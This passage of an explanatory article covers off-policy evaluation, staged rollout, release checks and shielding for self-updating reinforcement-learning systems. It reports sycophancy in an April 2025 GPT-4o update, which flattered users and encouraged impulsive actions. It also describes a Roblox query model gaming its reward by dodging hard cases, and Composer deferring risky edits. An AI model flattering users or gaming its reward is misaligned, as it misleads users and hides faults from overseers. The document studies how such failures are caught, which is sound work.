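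B accounts for half of the log but would account for 90% of the new policy's decisions, so each B record should count 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times. Each A record should count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. The estimated success rate of the new policy is

(250 × 0.2 + 300 × 1.8) / 1,000 = 0.59

which matches the true rate (0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 60%). The general formula is

V = (1/n) Σ wᵢRᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | sᵢ)

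Here π is the new policy, μ is the old one, and n is the number of records. Statisticians call this importance weighting. Engineers use the same ratio to reuse old records for training.

The estimate is right on average only if the old policy sometimes took each action the new one would take. If the old policy had always sent A, each record would have a weight of 0.1 and the estimate would be 5%, because the log would have no data on the other 90% of the new policy's decisions.

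Exploration fills this gap, and it can do so with little loss of performance. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues tested randomized recommendations on a small share of YouTube's traffic and found no statistically significant change in viewing time. They randomized only among videos the model already rated highly, because choosing at random from the whole catalogue would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations.

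The company also needs the old policy's probabilities. Chen and colleagues, engineers at YouTube, report that many of the logged recommendations came from systems outside their team's control, and that some of those systems didn't randomize at all. The team trained a second model to estimate the missing probabilities. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* instead describes YouTube as logging the probabilities.

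Bad estimates of these probabilities can ruin the result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates a programme of home visits to families, with 500 logged sequences of 16 decisions each. One standard weighted estimator had a root-mean-square error of about 1.1 with the correct probabilities and about 87 with a wrong model of them.

A logged probability can also be wrong. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (Karampatziakis, Kochman and colleagues, 2019) describes a Microsoft support bot that seeded its random choices with an ID and the user's query. At one point the ID started coming through empty for a large share of the data, which distorted the offline results. Without an ID, everyone who typed the same query would get the same choice, whatever probability the log recorded.

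### Why long sequences use up the data

Weights make an estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted records can dominate it. Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend checking the effective sample size, roughly the number of ordinary records that would be as informative:

n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ²

The average weight is 1, so the effective sample size is about n divided by the mean squared weight. In the message app, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64, so 1,000 records give an effective sample size of about 610.

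When decisions affect what happens later, each logged sequence is weighted by the product of the weights at its steps. If the two policies differ in the same way at every step, the mean squared weight over 20 steps is 1.64²⁰, or about 20,000. A million logged sequences would then be about as informative as 50 sequences collected by running the new policy.

The new policy would choose its preferred action, the first, at least 16 times out of 20 in about 96% of its sequences. The old policy, which flips a coin each time, does so in about 0.6%. Nearly all of the log therefore records situations that the new policy would rarely reach.

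The table shows how many times smaller the effective sample becomes when the old policy picks each of two actions half the time.

| New policy's split | 1 step | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% / 49% | 1.0004 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 55% / 45% | 1.01 | 1.2 | 21,000 |
| 90% / 10% | 1.64 | 20,000 | about 10²¹⁵ |

When a system learns in small updates, the log from one checkpoint can be very useful for evaluating the next, because the two are nearly the same. But small changes add up. If 34 updates in a week each moved the split by one percentage point in the same direction, it would go from 50% / 50% to 84% / 16%, and the original log's effective sample size would shrink by a factor of about 2,000 over 20 steps. Coding agents are harder to evaluate this way, because each token is an action and a single task can take thousands of them.

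The effective sample size can itself be misleading. More than three-quarters of the figure of 20,000 comes from sequences in which the old policy happened to choose the first action all 20 times, which occurs about once in a million sequences. A log of 100,000 sequences probably contains none of these, so the effective sample size calculated from it would be much too large. The same problem appeared in the economics survey's simulation. The true variance of the weights was about 73,000 at 32 steps and 5.8 billion at 64, but the variance estimated from 100,000 simulated sequences was lower at 64 steps than at 32.

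There are ways to reduce the noise. A reward can't depend on decisions made after it, so engineers can leave later steps out of its weight. They can also train a model to predict outcomes and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, this "doubly robust" estimate averages

q(s, π) + w(R − q(s, a))

where q(s, a) is the predicted reward for the logged action and q(s, π) is the prediction averaged over the new policy's choices. It is right on average if either the predictions or the probabilities are right. In the survey's simulation, with 2,000 sequences of 16 decisions, the error was 1.56 with weights on whole sequences, 0.60 with later steps left out, and 0.37 with the doubly robust method.

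Even with better methods, a real log may not show whether a new policy is better. The survey describes a 2021 analysis by Liao and colleagues of the first HeartSteps trial, which decided at random, up to five times a day for 42 days, whether to send an activity suggestion, with a 60% chance of sending one. They used data from 37 participants to evaluate a policy that had never run and would send suggestions only when people were at home or work. They avoided the long product of weights by estimating how often each policy would lead to each situation, which works only if the recorded situation captures everything relevant about the past. They estimated that, compared with no suggestions, the new policy would add 55 steps in the half hour after each decision, a gain of about 22%, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero.

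### Capping the weights

A simpler remedy is to cap the weights, replacing each w with min(w, c). This keeps any single record from dominating the estimate, but the estimate is no longer right on average. With a cap of 1.5 in the message app, B's weight falls from 1.8 to 1.5 and the estimate for the new policy falls from 59% to 50%. The company would conclude that the new policy was worse than the old one, which succeeded 55% of the time.

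YouTube capped the weights it used in training at e³, or about 20. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap to e⁵ (about 148) in a live experiment, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They suggest that with larger weights, the policy could overfit to a few logged actions that happened to earn high rewards. The same lucky records could mislead a team that picks policies by their weighted scores, though the experiment didn't measure evaluation error.

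The best cap varies between systems. The session-level retrieval paper got its best results with a cap of 0.5, which gives every record with a weight above 0.5 the same influence.

Karampatziakis and colleagues call capping a "temporary fix" and recommend better exploration. Suppose a bot has 20 possible actions, picks its top-ranked action 90% of the time, and otherwise picks any of the 20 at random. Each of the other actions has a probability of 0.5%. If a new policy picks one of those other actions half the time, its choice in those cases gets a weight of 200 when it appears in the log, and the effective sample is only about 1% of the log. Randomizing among plausible actions avoids such large weights. The team also penalized new policies for differing from the old one, which made the effective sample up to five times larger without much effect on the average reward.

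### Requiring evidence before an update

Even a good estimate can be too high by chance, so a company may want to be confident that an update meets a minimum standard. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposes an algorithm for this. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable risk δ. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged data to find one promising candidate, then tests it on the rest. If a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the company can keep its old policy. The test needs separate data because a bad candidate can win the search by luck, which is also why the previous section used a fresh batch of simulations.

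The safest of the paper's three bounds is

mean(X) − √(2σ² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

X stands for the weighted outcomes, each capped at c, and σ² is their sample variance. The outcomes can't be negative, so capping can only lower their average. That bias was a problem when the aim was an accurate estimate, but a lower bound remains valid when the average is biased downward.

For the message app, the minimum might be the old policy's 55%, with δ at 5%. With 1,000 test records, the lower bound for the new policy would typically be about 51%, so the algorithm would reject the update even though it is an improvement. The algorithm would need about 3,700 records to accept the update. The bound is cautious by design. In a simulation where it was allowed to be wrong 5% of the time, it was never wrong in 100,000 trials. The paper's other two bounds need less data, but they rely on approximations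 that can let the error rate exceed δ.

The guarantee is that the algorithm will return a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, if a malfunctioning learner proposed 1,000 updates that were all bad, about 50 could pass, so the guarantee doesn't mean that 95% of accepted updates are good. The guarantee also covers only average performance. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained harmed a small group of users and served everyone else well, so its average could have been above the minimum.

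A later paper allows users to specify the harm they want to prevent. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), call such algorithms Seldonian, after a fictional character. The user defines a measure g of undesirable behaviour, where anything above zero is unacceptable, and the algorithm must satisfy

P( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the policy that the algorithm produces from it. A user can set several such constraints, each with its own δ.

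The researchers tested this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The policy calculated insulin doses before meals, and updates were not allowed to make low blood sugar more common or more severe. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar in its reward often proposed policies that made the problem worse. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. The experiment was only a proof of principle. The framework also doesn't protect against harms the user didn't define.

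Both guarantees assume that the future will resemble the logged past. The 2015 paper warns that its probabilities are only approximate if the environment changes, and notes that advertisers often retrain daily for this reason. An online learner is a difficult case because its own updates can change how users behave. For example, a log from before the video app promoted cookery videos wouldn't include the extra viewing that followed, however many records it had.

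### Repeated updates and repeated checks

The risk also adds up over repeated updates. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects a formula in the original paper. The corrected formula limits the chance of accepting at least one bad policy in k updates to at most kδ. With δ at 5%, this limit reaches 100% after 20 updates, or about four days at Composer's fastest pace.

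To keep the total risk at 5% over 1,752 updates, a company can set a stricter δ of about 0.003% for each test. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of δ, the message app would need only about three times as many test records per update, or roughly 11,000. But each candidate would have to be tested on data that wasn't used to produce it, so the company would have to hold back some of the newest data from training.

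Repeatedly checking the same candidate as new data comes in creates a separate problem. A 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the team checks once, at a sample size fixed in advance. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 14%, and with 20 it is about 25%. A team that stops as soon as the result looks good is especially likely to stop at one of the misses.

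Stephan Bongers, of the Dutch research institute CWI, gives the example of someone who studies a friend's game records to see whether a different strategy would do better. If the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, the person might add more games and check again. The sample size would then depend on the earlier result, so the intervals' usual guarantee would no longer apply. To keep that guarantee, the person would have to start again with a new set of games.

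Anytime-valid inference allows repeated checks. It replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, which has an interval for every sample size and a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. A crude way to build one is to divide the 5% risk among the checks, giving the k-th check a share of 1/(k(k + 1)). The first check gets 2.5%, the second about 0.8%, and the total never exceeds 5% no matter how many checks follow. But each interval is wider than an ordinary one, so a team that checks only once would need more data to reach the same conclusion.

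Bongers and his collaborators are developing more efficient confidence sequences for off-policy evaluation. In a small grid game, their sequences kept the overall error rate within its limit during continuous monitoring, while ordinary confidence intervals did not. The work is still in progress, and its guarantees are approximate and require large samples.

### Replaying a learning rule

All the methods described so far require a finished policy, so they can help evaluate the next checkpoint but not the ones after it. A method called replay uses logged data to evaluate a learning algorithm.

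Replay needs a log in which the old system chose each action with equal probability. The engineers start the learning algorithm from scratch and show it the logged situations one at a time, in order. If it chooses the same action as the old system, they give it the logged reward and let it learn. If it chooses a different action, they discard the record, because nobody knows what reward that action would have produced.

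The old system chose among K actions at random, so the chance that its choice matches the algorithm's is 1/K in every situation, whichever action the algorithm picks. The matching records are therefore a fair sample of situations, and the algorithm learns from them much as it would have from live users. With 20 actions, a million records are enough to simulate about 50,000 decisions.

Replay's advantage over the simulated lifetimes in the previous section is that the responses come from real people, but it needs a great deal of data. Running 300 separate lifetimes of 50,000 decisions each would require about 300 million records, all from users who received random actions. For YouTube, which has millions of videos to choose from, the method would be impractical even if random recommendations were acceptable.

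One way to test a new algorithm on logged data is to discard the records where it would have chosen a different action from the old system. This suits decisions that stand alone, such as which headline to show to each new visitor, because discarding one visitor's record has no effect on the next visitor. In a sequence of decisions, the next logged situation follows from the old system's action, not the algorithm's, so engineers would have to keep only the sequences where the two matched at every step. With two actions and 20 steps, that is about one sequence in a million.

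Designers can avoid this by treating a sequence as a series of separate decisions. Microsoft did something similar when training its support bot, crediting the final outcome to an early choice even when a long conversation came between them. This made the problem manageable, but it can hide effects that build up over time. Suppose people tire of message B when they get it often, and its success rate falls from 60% to 45% under a policy that sends it 90% of the time. That policy would succeed only 45.5% of the time, but an estimate from a log in which each message went out half the time would be 59%.

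## What do staged rollout and checks between updates add?

A live test could have caught the mistake about message B, because people who received it 90% of the time would have got tired of it. Companies usually run live tests in stages, so that a bad version reaches few people before someone notices. A test of an online learner has to cover the learning as well as the starting version, and some products update so often that there is little time to test each checkpoint.

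### From unseen running to full release

A company can start with a shadow deployment, in which the new system receives live requests and computes answers, but users see only the old system's answers. This reveals crashes, slow responses and malformed output under real traffic, but not how people would react to the new answers. It is also a poor test of an online learner, which gets no rewards for answers that users never see. During this stage, the learner can train only on records of the old system's actions.

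The company can then give the new version to a small share of users and watch for serious failures. The more interactions it observes, the rarer the failures it is likely to see. If a harm occurs once in 100,000 interactions, the company would need about 300,000 interactions for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 test episodes (the chance of missing it is 0.99999³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%). At Tab's scale, 1% of the traffic would supply about that many before the next checkpoint. A product with 100,000 interactions a day would need 300 days at 1%.

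This calculation assumes that someone will recognize the harm. A crash is easy to recognize, but bad advice that pleases the user may not be. The calculation also assumes that the old version never causes the same harm. If the old version causes it once in 100,000 interactions and the new one twice, a single case doesn't show that the update increased the risk. The company would need about 2.4 million interactions with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

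A randomized comparison, or A/B test, can detect changes in averages that are too small to notice by watching. Seasons and news affect both groups equally, so they don't distort the result much. But the test covers only the metrics the company chose, and an average can hide harm to a small group of users.

Full release exposes the system to the rarest situations and to effects that appear only when everyone uses it. If something goes wrong, the company can restore the previous version, which limits how long the harm lasts but doesn't prevent it.

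### Testing the loop instead of one model

An A/B test of one checkpoint provides little evidence about the next. In their 2019 account of Microsoft's support bot, Karampatziakis and colleagues recommend testing single trained models first, which can expose mismatches between offline estimates and reality. Once those tests go well, the next test should give one group of users whichever checkpoint the self-updating loop has produced most recently and the other group the existing system. The result then reflects the learning rule, at least for the duration of the test, and can also reveal instability, such as a model that changes drastically at every update.

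A policy that keeps learning from its own data may need a long test. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a Facebook system that decided whether to send people notifications. Engineers screened policies on logged data, released one to a fraction of traffic, and retrained it daily on the data it generated. The A/B comparison was neutral at first and improved as the policy's own data replaced the old system's, so a shorter test would have missed the benefit. Early results can also be too favourable, as they were with Kongsilp's stricter judge.

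Karampatziakis and colleagues also advise training the loop only on the traffic it serves, because it will have to learn from its own data after release. Otherwise, one learner can benefit from another's exploration. Suppose a company tests two learners in the message app, where message A works 50% of the time and message B works 60%. The first learner picks a message at random 10% of the time and otherwise sends the one with the better record. The second always sends the one with the better record. If they share data, both soon learn that B is better. The second learner then succeeds 60% of the time, while the first succeeds 59.5% of the time because it still sends A 5% of the time.

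Based on the test, the company would pick the worse learner, the one that never explores. On its own, that learner gets stuck on message A in at least 20% of runs, so its average long-run success rate is at most 58%.

*Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that this reversal can happen when the worse algorithm explores too little. Sharing data didn't change which algorithm looked better for the algorithms studied that explore too much. The paper also proposes a check that fits into an ordinary staged rollout. The company gradually moves users to the apparent winner, and if overall performance gets worse, the winner was probably relying on the other algorithm's exploration.

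*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence of this kind of leakage in a real product. It analyses a test on a large recommender that assigned whole countries to either the old algorithm or a new one that promoted recently published content. The test changed the old algorithm's training data but not the algorithm itself. Among countries that kept the old algorithm, those whose viewing had overlapped more with those given the new one engaged more with the promoted content.

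### Why a loop on 1% of users may mislead

Keeping the data separate solves this problem but leaves each learner with less data. Brennan and colleagues point out that this makes both learners worse, especially the one with fewer users. A new loop with 1% of users would be at a large disadvantage against an existing one with 99%. The company can make the comparison fairer by giving each loop 1% and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, but neither loop would learn as it would at full scale.

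Jackson and colleagues say that Composer needs large batches of data to make progress because its reward signal is noisy. A test loop with 1% of the traffic would need 100 times as long to collect the same batch, so a five-hour cycle could take about three weeks. If the cycle stayed at five hours, each update would use 1% of the data, and the random error in its estimates would be about ten times as large. Either way, the test would show little about how the full-scale loop behaves after hundreds of updates.

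A small rollout also changes its environment less. If a video app promotes cookery videos to 1% of its users, creators will hardly notice, but if it promotes them to everyone, creators may make more of them, which would increase viewing again. Repeated retraining could therefore stabilise in a small test but cause runaway feedback after full release.

### Turning Lyft's learner on and off

Lyft faced a version of this problem with its ride-matching learner, because riders in a city share the same drivers. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tested the learner.

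The learner estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. and earns $300, and another starts there at the same time and earns $150, the estimate is $225. Every few seconds, the system uses these estimates to match waiting riders with available drivers. It then updates them with the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α(r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

where V(s) is the value of being in situation s, r is the fare, s′ is the situation at the destination, and d is the length of the trip. α sets the size of the update, and γ makes later earnings count for slightly less. If a trip leaves a driver better off than the estimate predicted, the estimate rises.

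If Lyft had used this system for half of a city's riders, the learner would have spread drivers more evenly across the city, which would also have helped the other riders. The difference between the two groups would then have understated the benefit. If the new system had instead taken well-placed drivers away from the other group, the difference could have overstated the benefit.

Lyft instead used a switchback experiment, in which everyone in a region gets the same system at any one time and the region alternates between systems. In the simplified version that Azagirre and colleagues describe, each week is divided into 168 one-hour blocks. A random draw decides which system runs in the first hour, the other system runs in the second, and so on through the week in pairs. The following week reverses every assignment, so over the two weeks each system runs once in every hour of the week. Each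 region gets its own random draws.

The difficulty is that one system's effects continue after the switch. Drivers whom the learner sent downtown are still there when the old system takes over. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) calls this carryover, and also considers anticipation, in which a future switch affects present behaviour. Lyft discarded the data immediately before and after each switch. It found that most metrics took two to three hours to settle after the learner took over, so a steady measurement required blocks of more than four hours. A week has only 42 four-hour blocks, so each test took much longer.

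*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) describes a trade-off between switching often, which balances the two systems over time, and waiting for earlier effects to fade. The tests in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* can help with this choice, but they give only a lower bound on how long these effects last.

Lyft repeatedly switched the learner on and off for a month in all its regions. With the learner on, the share of ride requests for which Lyft couldn't find a driver fell by 13%. Rider cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of five-star ratings rose by 1%. The company estimated the gain at over $30 million a year in revenue and rolled the system out everywhere in 2021. These are Lyft's own figures, and the revenue figure comes from its internal models.

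Behdin and colleagues say the experiment validated safety as well as performance. The experiment is better evidence than a test on 1% of users, because the learner controlled whole cities during its blocks. But the published results cover only service, satisfaction and revenue, so they don't show, for example, whether particular groups of drivers were worse off.

Switchbacks are also unsuited to slow effects. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) rejects them for measuring how creators and job posters respond to a change, because these people adapt over days and carry their new habits into the next block. At Lyft, a driver who gradually became dissatisfied and quit after three months would have spent time under both systems, so a switchback couldn't show which one caused the driver to quit.

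### Composer's five-hour check

Composer's developers have much less time to test each version. In each five-hour cycle, they collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint, turn the users' responses into rewards, and update the weights. They then check the new checkpoint for significant regressions using a set of evaluations that includes CursorBench, the company's own benchmark. If the results are good, they release it.

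This check can stop a broken checkpoint before any user sees it, but it can detect only the problems its tests cover. Cursor had to use monitoring to catch Composer's habit of putting off risky edits. Some consequences also take longer than one cycle to appear. According to Jackson and colleagues, users currently respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but a subtle bug in that edit might not surface for weeks.

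Cursor also compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Edits by the improved version were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses were 10.3% faster. These results suggest that the process can improve the product. Whether an edit remains in the code is also a more demanding measure than whether a user accepts it. But Cursor doesn't give the test's length, number of users or margins of error, or specify whether the treatment was a single checkpoint or a model that kept updating.

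Roblox, an online game platform, had more time to test a frozen model. In *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search*, Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model that interprets players' searches. During development, they tried an on-policy method, but the model learned to avoid parts of the task where it was likely to score badly. For example, it labelled more searches as needing no results, because the reward then left out the search-quality score. They trained the final model with an offline method instead.

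The frozen model first ran unseen on live traffic for a week, with no failed requests and 99% of responses in under 400 milliseconds. Roblox then ran a four-day A/B test with 10% of traffic in each group. It enabled only one of the model's functions, writing extra search queries, and left the rest of the search system unchanged. The number of games that users found through search and played for more than a minimum time rose by 0.34%, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

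The two stages took 11 days, enough time for about 50 five-hour updates. A five-hour test on the same traffic would have collected about a nineteenth as much data as the four-day test, and its random error would have been more than four times as large. It could easily have missed a change of 0.34% in either direction. A company can get a more precise result by pooling data from many checkpoints, but that result is an average and could hide one bad checkpoint.

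### Many chances to miss a bad update

Even a very good release check will miss some harmful updates if it runs often enough. Suppose each update has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and passing the check, and that the updates are independent. The chance of at least one such update in a year of 1,750 is

1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.83

or 83%. With the same check, the chance would be about 31% for a system that updates daily and 5% for one that updates weekly.

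Successive checkpoints aren't independent, because each one starts from the last and goes through the same tests. This probably makes the 83% too high, since failures would tend to cluster. But it also means that a harm the tests don't cover could get through one check after another and last for weeks instead of five hours.

A stricter check rejects more harmless updates. If the company measured 20 independent things and rejected an update whenever any of them looked worse, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, it would reject 64% of harmless updates (1 − 0.95²⁰). Engineers would soon be tempted to overrule the check or loosen it.

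Using the same tests for every update also means that, after hundreds of updates, part of the live version's score may come from quirks of the test set. The remedy is fresh test cases, as with the simulated lifetimes, but someone has to write or collect them. Anytime-valid methods don't remove the need for fresh cases, because they deal with repeated looks at one comparison, and each checkpoint requires a new comparison.

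### When every update passes but the system gets worse

Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's release check as protection against an update that is worse than the previous version. A system can pass such a check every time and still get steadily worse. If each update lowers the success rate by 0.1 percentage points, a suite of 1,000 tasks can't reliably detect the drop, so every update can pass. With an update every five hours, the total loss is 3.4 points after a week and about 14 after a month.

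Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where each new drug may be slightly worse than the one it replaces. They call it bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it in medical software that gets repeated updates. In their framework, an update is acceptable if no measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one measure improves:

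m_k(new) ≥ m_k(old) − ε_k for every measure k, and m_k(new) > m_k(old) for at least one

The margin allows useful trade-offs, but the losses can add up even if the tests are perfectly accurate. For example, one tool that looks for blocked blood vessels in brain scans had a sensitivity of 87% (the share of real blockages it found) and a specificity of 89% (the share of clear scans it correctly passed). Suppose the margin lets each update lower either measure by up to one percentage point, and each update raises sensitivity by 0.1 points and lowers specificity by one. Every update is acceptable compared with the previous version, but after ten updates sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 79%.

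The remedy is to also compare each update with a fixed reference, such as the version that passed the original release tests. In the brain-scan example, the second update would fail because specificity would be two points below the reference. In the example with 1,000 tasks, the total loss would exceed the test's margin of error within about a week.

Comparing updates only with a fixed reference isn't enough, because a system could improve greatly and then lose all its gains without falling below the original version. The company therefore needs to compare each update with both the original version and the current one. In simulations, Feng and colleagues found that performance often declined gradually under simple policies that made only one of these comparisons. Policies that limited the rate of bad approvals over the whole sequence of updates reduced this decline without blocking many good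 updates. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same, but an online learner's users change.

The reference model should also run on current data, because a success rate of 80% at release isn't comparable with 75% a year later if users now ask for harder things. A company can keep the original version running for a small random group of users and compare it with the latest checkpoint. The group would miss out on any improvements, but without it the company couldn't easily tell whether the model had got worse or the requests had got harder.

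### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

All of these stages depend on measuring the right thing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that passed the company's checks but had to be withdrawn within days.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company noted that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

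Before release, the model went through offline evaluations, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts, and an A/B test with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, but the release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable test results, and it released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

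The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

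On May 2, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

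This was a periodic release rather than continuous learning. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it trained and tested each one before release. The case still matters for online reinforcement learning because the update also used feedback from ordinary users as a reward, and the A/B test relied partly on the same ratings. If users reward flattery, a model that learns to flatter them will do well in both training and testing. Testing with more users or for longer would have measured more precisely how much people liked the model, but not whether it was good for them.

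OpenAI had some advantages that developers of an online learner would lack. Its testers examined the same version that users later received, and their doubts were on record before release. Composer's five-hour cycle would leave little time for such testing, and even less to discuss whether to act on vague misgivings.

Reversal was also simpler for OpenAI because it had a single previous version to restore. About five days passed between the start of the rollout and the end of the reversal, enough for 24 updates at Composer's pace. With a continuous loop, engineers would have had to work out which of those checkpoints was still sound and which data to discard. They would also have had to change the reward, or the restored checkpoint would have started learning to flatter users again.

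## What can be limited or caught while the system is running?

Engineers can avoid some repeated checkpoint testing by restricting what the system can do instead of predicting what it will learn. If a limit holds for every policy the learner could reach, updates can't break it.

For example, if Oralytics' limits on the probability of a prompt were 20% and 80%, a participant would average between 28 and 112 prompts over 140 decisions, whatever the algorithm learned. In the earlier notation, a rule that holds for every policy in Π also holds for π_k, regardless of the history or the number of updates.

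### Shielding a water tank

A shield is a program that blocks any action that could lead the system to break a safety rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to one litre a second flows out, and between one and two litres a second flow in while the inlet valve is open. A learner opens and closes the valve to save energy, but has to learn by trial and error how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

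The engineers first write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G means "at every moment" and ∧ means "and", so the tank must never run dry or overflow. Another clause requires the valve to stay in each new position for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

Next, they write a rough model of the tank. It contains the ranges for the flows but no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater because the heater doesn't affect the rule.

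A program then combines the rule and the model into a game. An opponent picks the flows, within the model's ranges, and the controller picks the valve's position. For this tank, the game has 602 states. The program finds the set W of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows the actions that stay inside this set:

allowed(g, l) = { a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W }

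Here g is the current state of the game, l is the latest reading of the water level, and δ gives the state that follows action a.

The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which could add six litres. Opening it at 94 litres could therefore fill the tank, and an alarm at 99 litres would come too late to prevent that.

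Finally, the engineers connect the shield to the learner. The shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions, or it can check the policy's choice and replace a forbidden action with an allowed one. For example, if the policy selects opening the valve at 96 litres, the shield keeps the valve closed. The learner may keep choosing forbidden actions indefinitely, so the engineers can't remove the shield once the policy seems safe.

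The shield's construction does not depend on the policy, so its safety guarantee still holds after the policy is updated. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states that every outcome of any policy under a shield is safe, during and after learning.

### When the model is wrong

The proof assumes the model includes everything the real tank can do. If a worn valve let in three litres a second, opening it at 93 litres could add nine litres and flood the room. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the controller wins the game automatically if the tank does something the model rules out.

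*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a mine. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because it could ignite the gas. The model includes the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no setting of the pump satisfies both rules, and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

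Their system watches for such violations, pauses the learner, and automatically repairs the specification. It corrects the assumption first, then weakens the safety rules if necessary, as it would be in the mine, where the two rules conflict. In a simulated mine and an Atari game, learners with the repaired shields followed their specifications and earned nearly the best possible reward. But a mine's operators would probably want to decide for themselves, in advance, whether to risk a flood or an explosion.

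Engineers often don't know how likely an action is to cause an accident, so they estimate the probability from data. Suppose an action causes an accident 2% of the time and the limit is 1%. The chance of seeing no accidents in 50 tries is 36% (0.98⁵⁰). If that happens, a shield that uses the observed rate of 0% would allow the action. A cautious shield would block it, because 50 tries without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of up to 6%.

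*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in simple simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man. Shields based on the observed rates often missed the required level of safety with small or moderate amounts of data. Cautious shields met it, but their learners earned less reward until more data came in. In one environment, the smallest samples left too much uncertainty for the researchers to build a cautious shield.

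The researchers used a simulator to sample every action in every situation. A live system can't safely do this, because it would have to take dangerous actions to learn about them. Data also can't prove that an event never happens, and Behdin and colleagues warn that a learner may wrongly treat rare, very damaging events as impossible.

A shield can instead update its estimates while the learner runs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) points out that a shield that is too strict may block the exploration that would show which actions are safe. If the data puts an action's risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and never learns more about it, while an optimistic shield allows it even though its risk may exceed the limit. The method also assumes that the environment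 doesn't change, but users may respond to what the system does. Because an adaptive shield changes after release, engineers have to validate its learning rule too.

### Why shields don't fit free text

Current demonstrations of shielding are small. For example, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a shield to keep an agent away from lava in a grid world, and the software generates the model automatically from the game.

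The water tank has two actions, and its safety rule depends on three ranges of water level. A language model is harder to shield, mainly because nobody can write "never mislead the user" as a formula that a program can check, or model everything a reader might do after reading a sentence. The number of possible replies is a smaller obstacle. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could take about 10⁴⁷⁰ forms, but a shield could check one token at a time.

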